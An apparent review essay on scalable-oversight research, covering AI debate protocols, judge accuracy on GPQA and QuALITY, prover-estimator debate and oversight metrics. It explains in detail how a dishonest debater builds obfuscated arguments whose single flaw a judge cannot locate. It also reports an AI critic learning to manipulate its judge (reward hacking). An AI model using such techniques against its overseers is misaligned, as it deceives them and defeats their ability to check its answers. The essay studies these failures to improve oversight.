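Harder exam questions would restore the gap between judge and model but keep the exam format. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists four features of the classic benchmark: it is text only, has a short time horizon, is easy to grade, and consists of tasks at which expert humans are superior. The article calls this recipe obsolete, gives GPQA as the emblematic case, and recommends giving up at least one of the features. It is about measuring what models can do, but for oversight research the list also identifies conditions that are constant across GPQA questions and may change when people supervise real work.

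| Feature | On a GPQA question | In other supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | The judge can read everything the model had to work from | The evidence may include images, equipment or running software |
| Short time horizon | The makers budgeted 15 minutes for an expert to answer | A project may last weeks, and early mistakes may affect everything after them |
| Easy to grade | One option matches the key | Experts may have to weigh several qualities, and may disagree |
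| Expert human superiority | An expert wrote the question and knew the intended answer | No expert may know whether the result is right |

The text-only format matters even for simple tasks. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while light testing by the staff suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. An ordinary person could supervise a model on this task by looking at the parts, whereas a GPQA judge can check a model's claims against the world only by searching for what other people have written.

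A judge can inspect a smaller share of the work when the task is longer. The solution to a GPQA question fits on a page, and a patient judge can question every step. Epoch AI suggests asking a model to write a C compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) that works as well and as efficiently as commonly used ones. A judge couldn't read that whole program closely and would have to choose which parts to examine. A protocol that works when the judge can read everything may not help with that choice.

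#### A key that records only the final answer

GPQA is easy to grade, but its answer key records only which option is right, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. A judge can therefore score well without following the science. Zollicoffer and colleagues provide some evidence of how this could happen. They studied programs that try to detect wrong answers from a model's written reasoning, and they replaced every final answer with the correct one so that the programs couldn't use it. Their own detector ignores the meaning of the reasoning and measures surface features, such as whether hedging words become more frequent, how step length varies, and whether ten attempts at the same question converge on the same vocabulary.

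On GPQA Diamond this detector scored between 57% and 74%, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. The score is roughly how often the detector rates a wrong case as more suspicious than a right one, so 50% is chance. The style of a solution therefore carries some information about whether it is correct. Human judges might pick up similar signs of uncertainty and become more accurate without understanding any more. They would then do badly against a system that writes with equal assurance whether it is right or wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test human judges, so this is only a possibility, but a GPQA score can't rule it out.

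Tasks that are hard to grade can still have expert verdicts. Epoch AI cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' work. It also suggests using other established forms of judgement, such as peer review at machine learning conferences. Oversight researchers could do the same by having less expert judges assess the work, with a protocol's help, before seeing the official marks. This would provide a trusted comparison without multiple-choice answers, though it would depend on how well the official judges agree with one another.

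Problems can also be easy to grade when no expert has solved them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. The program's verdict could serve as a hidden label. GPQA can't provide labels for questions that experts can't answer, because its labels come from experts.

Barnes gives a reason to vary these features in practice. She recalls that a few years ago models were in some sense at expert level in answering questions, and benchmarks put them at PhD level, but they were less useful than the average person. Skill at answering closed-form questions had developed separately from skill at other work, and skill at judging closed-form answers may not carry over any better.

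When METR's researchers tune a model's set-up on some of their tasks and test it on the rest, Rein would like the two groups of tasks to differ as much as the benchmark differs from the real world. He doesn't think they do yet. Oversight researchers who refine a debate protocol on GPQA's physics questions and then test it on the chemistry questions have a similar problem, because they have changed the subject but kept all four of Epoch AI's features the same.

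## Human debates over physics problems

In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI staged debates between people over physics puzzles, with the debaters standing in for highly capable AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, compare the oversight problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. They wanted rules under which the physicist does best by answering correctly.

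The debates used questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water (the air weighs almost nothing). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

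The researchers wanted puzzles that smart judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with little formal mathematics and no single decisive argument. In general, they were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show what a slinky does, but none of the researchers could easily explain why. Other questions proved underspecified when someone tried to argue the dishonest side and found that its case was reasonable.

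At first the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing, and of people who had seen one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But online workers tend to hurry, and when the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour, the debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers then dropped the baselines and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. This made it much quicker to try new rules, but it means the evidence is mainly the researchers' own account of how debates went wrong.

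### How the rules changed

In a free-text debate, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the judge away from the weak part of the case. The researchers therefore split the debate into rounds. Each debater makes two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, which should concern something small enough to assess.

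This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch in meaning.

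The answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it must either commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original. Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers proposed bringing in a teammate who had read only the early rounds, or going back and replaying the debate.

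Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list several further repairs:

| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| The dishonest debater made true claims that together gave a misleading picture | Debaters could make the next round about which answer the claims support |
| The dishonest debater kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended | Choosing the next topic cost a debater a small part of their score |
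| A false claim of 99.99% certainty beat an honest 98% in 98 cases out of 100 | A scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities |
| Debaters disagreed about what the puzzle meant | A neutral person with no more physics than the judge answered questions about the wording |
| Hired judges were inattentive or reasoned badly | Judges had to get five out of five reasoning questions right, and at least one easy physics problem wrong |

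### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

None of these changes fixed a problem Barnes had run into while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets had to travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

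Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and describe how to construct one. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false answer, F.

1. The debater picks a related claim, A, that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, it's the second. If A is false, it's the first (in formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true). The honest debater doesn't know whether A is true, so can't say which statement to attack.
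2. The debater supports each of the two statements in the same way, with fresh claims that also have even odds. There are now four statements, and one is false.
3. After eight rounds of splitting there are 256 statements, and still only one is false.

To win, the honest debater has to steer the debate to the one false statement by guessing correctly at each of eight two-way choices, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening. Otherwise, the judge sees a true statement and sides with the dishonest debater.

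The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest debater may need 256 steps to defend a true answer. A dishonest opponent can then insist that there is a mistake somewhere without saying where. The judge hears the same exchange when the argument is flawed and the critic is honest. That critic can only say that each step is about 99.6% likely to be true, which is very hard to distinguish from 100%. Barnes and Christiano found margins nearly as small when they partly wrote out honest arguments for their own puzzles. With less than half of the argument expanded, there were already around 30 steps, and the widest disagreement at the end points was between roughly 100% and 96%.

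Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that checking one of J requirements at random guarantees only a 1/J chance of catching a violation. For a 90% chance of finding the flaw here, a judge would have to check 231 of the 256 steps, which would take almost eight hours at two minutes each. Judges also make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues point out that every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. A judge who wrongly rejects one true step in a hundred would reject about 90% of sound arguments over 231 checks.

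Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. A standard test proves that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. Knowing which half of the claim is false would go a long way toward factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this trick, because factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments gave judges no similar reason for distrust, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every puzzle they were studying.

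The difficulty comes partly from how experts know things. A physicist may be rightly confident after solving hundreds of similar problems, but be unable to write an argument in which a layperson can verify every step. A long argument written for laypeople may then be as hard for the physicist to search for flaws as for anyone else. This contradicted the assumption in the original proposal for debate that debaters play optimally. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that with optimal play, a judge with modest computing power could get right answers to problems in PSPACE, the large class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But optimal play can require unlimited computing power, which would let the honest debater always find the flaw.

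### Prover-estimator debate

The main theoretical reply came five years later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which no longer requires the honest critic to locate the mistake. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person judges one small claim. If the prover got the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

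In the example with 256 statements, an estimator that can't locate the flaw can give each statement a 1/256 chance of being false. The prover can't locate it either, so it will almost certainly pick a true statement, where the estimator's error is only 1/256. Obfuscation therefore brings the prover almost no reward. The prover is also rewarded for its opening answer, and the reward is higher when that answer agrees with the estimator's opening estimate. If the prover can't, on average, distinguish the estimates from the truth, it does best by answering correctly.

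The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- **Stability.** Small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. In a chain of 256 steps that all have to be true, ρ = 256.
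- **Provability.** An honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its own argument.
- **Reliable human judgement** of the small claims at the end. The proof treats these judgements as the truth, and the paper leaves systematic human error as an open problem.
- **Successful training.** The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers and nobody could run it. Its size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The relevant factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

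If only stability fails, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that evidence from noisy experiments may often be stable, while mathematical proofs may not be. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about the physics puzzles were long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them, so the new protocol might reject them along with the false ones unless the debaters found arguments with more redundancy.

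A July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the theory's main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability. Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. The critic can now win by showing that the argument is too fragile, and otherwise picks a subclaim to pursue. For example, suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, and checking one of the 66 at random will expose an error at least a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 do, a single misdescribed paper is enough to overturn the claim, and the critic would have to check all 50. The prover therefore loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

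This version's guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer checks if it only asks for human judgements and uses no information about how people reach them. Changing the rules of debate therefore won't remove the problem for fragile arguments unless researchers also drop that restriction.

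In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train models under prover-estimator rules. They used small Llama models and reading questions from QuALITY, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The training didn't work, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%, although it had access to the passage.

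Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but the first limitation they list is the size of the models. They also kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws. They say the result doesn't refute the protocol. It also doesn't yet show whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

### What a failure on an easy question is worth

The best reason to use closed-form questions as a first filter is that the faults they expose are likely to recur on harder tasks. The physics debates support this reasoning. Barnes could recognise that the Bernoulli argument was flawed only because she knew its conclusion was wrong, and the method of obfuscation does not depend on physics or on a short list of possible answers.

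Barnes and colleagues recognized that failure would be more informative than success. They wrote that if laypeople can't get experts to answer honestly, it will probably also be difficult to train systems with superhuman expertise to answer honestly on open-ended tasks. But even if debate worked on the hardest questions and against the most devious strategies they could find, they might still be unsure whether it would work with superhuman debaters.

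Some invented figures show when this asymmetry holds. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a method is good enough for superhuman systems. A method that is good enough would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and one that isn't would still pass 60% of the time. Now suppose instead that weak debaters or poor rules spoil many of the trials, so that the pass rates fall to 60% and 30%. Bayes' rule gives the revised chances that the method is good enough:

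| Quality of the trial | After a success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good debaters and rules | 40% | 5% |
| Weak debaters or poor rules | 46% | 20% |

Failure is much more informative than success in a good trial, but not in a bad one, because good methods often fail there too. With these figures, success in a bad trial is more informative than failure.

Guan and Hou's result belongs in the second row, as do most of the early failures at OpenAI. Evasion counted against free-text debate, and structured rounds reduced it. Later work with other formats and stronger models found benefits that had not appeared in the early short debates on QuALITY, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Some faults recur with AI debaters, though. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) trained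 models to debate mathematics problems. Accuracy improved, but they had to limit the length of the critic's replies because the critic otherwise learned to manipulate the judge.

Obfuscation is stronger evidence than the early failures because better debaters might not remove it. A more capable honest debater would find the flaw in a given argument sooner, but an equally capable opponent could build a larger argument. But obfuscation won't necessarily get worse on every harder task. A conclusion that rests on much overlapping evidence could be easier to defend than the answer to a short physics puzzle in which every step matters. The physics debates were also harder than real oversight in some ways, since AI systems can be copied for cross-examination and a judge of an important decision could take longer than ten minutes.

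It's also unclear how often experts would miss these flaws. When a reader asked whether the researchers had tested if other experts could find the mistakes, they said they had not done so systematically. They added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, so AI debaters could be better at it. But a physicist who hadn't taken part might have found the error in the Bernoulli argument within minutes.

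## The same science questions with and without a hidden source text

In OpenAI's physics debates, the judge could see the whole puzzle but knew less physics than the debaters. Many later experiments instead gave the debaters a text that the judge wasn't allowed to read, which created an information gap. A capability gap is a difference in knowledge or skill that remains when everyone has the same material. Supervisors with enough time can close an information gap by reading the text, but reading it won't make them as capable as the system they supervise.

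### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, suits experiments with an information gap because a judge who hasn't read the story has little to go on. Short debates in 2022 had not helped judges with these questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters. Judges were more accurate when skilled people debated than when weak AI models did. In consultancy, judges did worse with a skilled human consultant than with a weak AI one. Michael and colleagues warned that they had tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that it was unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

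Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate again helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as genuine if the same words appeared in the text. According to a later review of the results by Google DeepMind researchers, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments, and extra rounds of debate made no difference. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages. That helps someone who hasn't read the story, but a supervisor who has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

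### Nine tasks and two kinds of gap

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything. It used 128 questions from each of nine question sets, each reduced to two options, the right answer and a wrong one.

| Kind of task | Question sets | The debaters' advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
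| Hidden text | QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation | They can read the text |
| No hidden text | GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), GSM8K (school maths problems), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) | Greater ability only |
| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Greater ability only |

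The judges were language models instead of humans. From weakest to strongest, they were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equally strong), and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemini Pro 1.5 also argued both sides over three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn.

In the main experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant to argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. This is meant to simulate the worst case of training on human ratings, where the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Debate beat this form of consultancy on the tasks overall. Kenton and colleagues point out that the comparison favors debate, because the judge hears only the wrong side in half the consultancy runs but always hears both sides in a debate.

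The judge's own unaided answer is a more demanding baseline. The tasks with a hidden text also had a second baseline, in which the judge read the text and answered directly. This measures how well the judge would do without the information gap the researchers created.

Compared with the judge's unaided answer, debate had these effects:

| Judge | With a hidden text | Without a hidden text |
| --- | --- | --- |
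| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The second column leaves out the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. There, too, debate made no clear difference, with p = 0.11.)

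When the source text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of the four. But all four did best when they read the text themselves, so debate only partly made up for not having it.

Without a hidden text, the only favourable result is for GPT-3.5, and it is weak. If debate had no effect and the four comparisons were independent, at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower would occur about 14% of the time. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that the Gemini Pro 1.5 result is of little use for studying oversight because the model was judging itself. They therefore rely on the other two judges and conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none. It's reasonable to set aside Gemini Pro 1.5, because there was no gap between judge and debaters. The Gemma result is harder to dismiss, since people may one day be as far below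 the systems they supervise as Gemma was below its debaters.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates without a hidden text in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't make use of it. One genuine quotation can settle a question when the judge is missing a text, but in these logic problems the judge had all the information it needed and still couldn't work out who was right.

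### GPQA in both groups

The experiment uses GPQA twice to compare the two kinds of gap on the same questions. In one version, the debaters read and quote an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the judge can't see. The other version has no explanation. In both versions, a judge answering alone sees only the question and two options. If debate helps more in the first version, the difference must come from the explanation or from random variation.

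However, besides creating an information gap, the explanation shows both debaters which answer is right, so the honest one can't be mistaken. It also lets the judge see an expert's words, which a program has verified as genuine. Nobody could provide either of these for a question that no expert can answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler.

The significance tests pool all the tasks of each kind, so the p-values above don't isolate GPQA. The tasks with a hidden text also include stories and encyclopaedia articles, while the others include logic and school arithmetic. Part of the difference between the two columns may come from the subjects, or from how well a judge can already answer without help. A model has little basis for answering questions about a story it hasn't read, but it may already answer many MMLU questions correctly, which leaves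 less room for improvement. With 128 GPQA questions, each score has a margin of error of up to nine points either way, so even the separate GPQA results could easily miss a modest effect.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports later figures for GPQA without a hidden text. On every question, two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model defended its own answer against the other. In a control condition, each model wrote its case without seeing the other's, and the judge read both.

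| Debaters | Judge | Always trusting the better debater | Two separate arguments | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 60.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 60.3% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o mini | 65.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

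There were 126 questions for the first pair of debaters and 101 for the second, so debate and separate arguments differed by four questions at most. The weaker judge did about as well as a coin. (The paper's scores for judges without help, 23–26%, are about what guessing among four options would produce, so they aren't comparable.)

The paper's proposed protocol did better, at 66–77% on GPQA. It has the two models try to settle their disagreement between themselves, and they may change their minds. They nearly always reached agreement, and in the cases checked the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge therefore contributes almost nothing, and the paper assumes that the models are generally trying to find the truth. This is a good way to get answers from honest models, but it doesn't test whether a judge can catch a dishonest one.

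Newer models haven't made the results much clearer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, with no hidden text. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

This limits what anyone can infer from the claim that "debate works on GPQA". If GPQA follows the pattern of the two groups in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a team would report a clear benefit if it used only the version with a hidden explanation, but little or none if it used only the plain version. Either way, it would have used expert science questions, strong debaters and a weak judge. A result for one kind of gap between debaters and judge doesn't establish what would happen with another, and the gap between people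 and a superhuman system may differ from both.

Debate may still be able to close a capability gap, even though its effects were small without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues suspect their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. They also didn't train the debaters to win, although the theory of debate assumes skilled debaters.

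### When accuracy is the wrong measure

A real system usually chooses what to claim. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with open roles. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it chooses and an opponent has to argue for the other. On the tasks without a hidden text, the model chose correctly 84% of the time.

Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but rejected right choices somewhat more often. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and compare two judges:

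- **The trusting judge** accepts 95% of the model's answers, right or wrong. Its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 81%.
- **The critical judge** accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.50 ≈ 79%.

The trusting judge is more accurate, but it catches only one wrong answer in twenty. If developers trained the model on that judge's verdicts, they would reward nearly every mistake.

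Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, take this objection to its limit. Their example is a judge who believes whatever the system answers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such a judge would be right on over 90% of a sample of school maths problems. They propose to measure instead how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

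ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the system argues for that answer. The two needn't sum to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. If a judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

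In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we score, so the measure gives the same information as the judge's own score. In consultancy, the measure and the judge's score can differ. The measure also allows a comparison with an unaided judge, since a system would then gain by arguing for whatever the judge already believes.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models that argued to the judge had a calculator, which the judge lacked, so they had an advantage in tools as well as ability. The scores below use squared errors instead of logarithms and can range from −2 to 2.

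| Protocol | Agent score difference |
| --- | --- |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did slightly better than the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, which suggests that asking questions made this judge easier to manipulate. The experiment is small, and its authors call it demonstrative. Using their measure still requires knowing which answer is true, and it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that has its own reasons to deceive.

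### When an AI critic helps

The models in Kenton and colleagues' experiment are now more than two years old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models, again with no hidden text, to try to find out why debate helps in some cases but not others. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program could check. In the puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured squares.

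One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. The judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same but has no critic, so the comparison isolates the critic's effect.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which a judge can't inflate by always giving the same verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R). For correct solutions, P is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge labels "correct". P and R are defined the same way for incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a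 macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 score is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
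| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right solutions barely changed. On the code tasks, adding a second independent consultant didn't produce the same improvement, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from extra text or computing time.

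The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. On code, the pair that gained 14 points had a gap of 8.5 points between debater and judge, while the pair with the largest gap, 13.2 points, gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found two better indicators:

- **The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions.** In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at this, even though the critic was better at solving the problems.
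- **The judge checked what the critic said.** The judges in the successful pairs worked through the problem for themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts in full debates. For the gpt-oss judge, this share fell from 82% with a consultant to 31% in a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's objection when it should have tested it.

The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Also, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in every pair, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

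In a follow-up, Elasky and colleagues kept the programming problems and arguments of their first pair and replaced only the judge, using a model as large as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3. Giving the original judge shorter instructions improved its verdicts in consultancy, which cut the advantage to about 7 points. Changing the judge, or even its instructions, can therefore change how useful debate looks on the same problems.

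It is also unclear how much of debate these experiments test. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference once the judge had seen the critic's first response. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues saw none between two and four turns. Yet debate, as OpenAI's researchers conceived it, relies on successive rounds to narrow a dispute until a judge can settle it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their maths problems may have been too simple for extra rounds to matter. If such tasks need only a single critique, good results on them would be weak evidence that debate works for the long, branching arguments it was designed for.

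Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check two things before using debate to reward a model. The critic should be better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge should verify the critic's claims. The first check requires knowing which solutions are wrong, so developers can run it on programming problems but not on work that nobody can grade. The second check requires only the judge's written reasoning.

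## Choosing the right answer compared with finding the error in a solution

A judge can reject a wrong solution without knowing what is wrong with it. Elasky and colleagues could check for this because their judges wrote out their reasoning, but most oversight experiments score only the verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, attribute this to the large amount of time experts need to mark the errors in a long solution, whereas a closed-form question already comes with the label needed to score a verdict.

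### How a judge can score 70% by understanding 40%

Suppose a judge hears 100 debates, each between two answers. The judge understands 40 of them well enough to choose correctly and flips a coin for the other 60, of which about 30 come out right:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

The score is 70%, but 30 of the 70 right verdicts are luck. With four options the same judge would score 55%. In general, a judge who understands a share k of the cases and guesses among n options on the rest scores s = k + (1 − k) / n. A researcher who knows s can therefore work backwards:

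k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

This kind of guessing need not distort a comparison of protocols. Suppose lay judges score 55% unaided and 70% with debate, and experts score 85%. If everyone guesses between two options when they don't understand a case, these scores correspond to understanding 10%, 40% and 70% of the cases. The performance gap recovered is 0.5 with either set of figures. But the raw scores overstate how much of the work the judges supervised, since judges who scored 70% with debate understood only 40% of the cases.

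The formula also assumes that the judge either understands a case or guesses. A second judge who understood 60 of 100 debates, was talked into the wrong answer in 20, and flipped a coin for the last 20 would also score 70%. If developers trained debaters on these verdicts, the first judge's coin flips would favour neither side, but the second judge would reward whatever deception worked in those 20 debates.

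### Clues in the answer options

Judges can also beat chance without understanding the science. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount. Nine of the ten options have a unit and the right one is a bare "0", so someone who knows no physics can pick it as the odd one out. Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly calculated what the gas gains, couldn't find that number among the options, and chose the nearest one, 3.2.

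Bad reasoning can also lead to the right option. A debater might claim that entropy never changes at constant temperature, and a judge who believed this would correctly choose zero. The same judge would be wrong about nitrogen that doubles its volume by expanding into a vacuum. Its temperature also stays constant (treating the gas as ideal), but the total entropy rises by 2.9 joules per kelvin. Since the judge would get full marks on the first question, the score would not reveal the mistaken belief.

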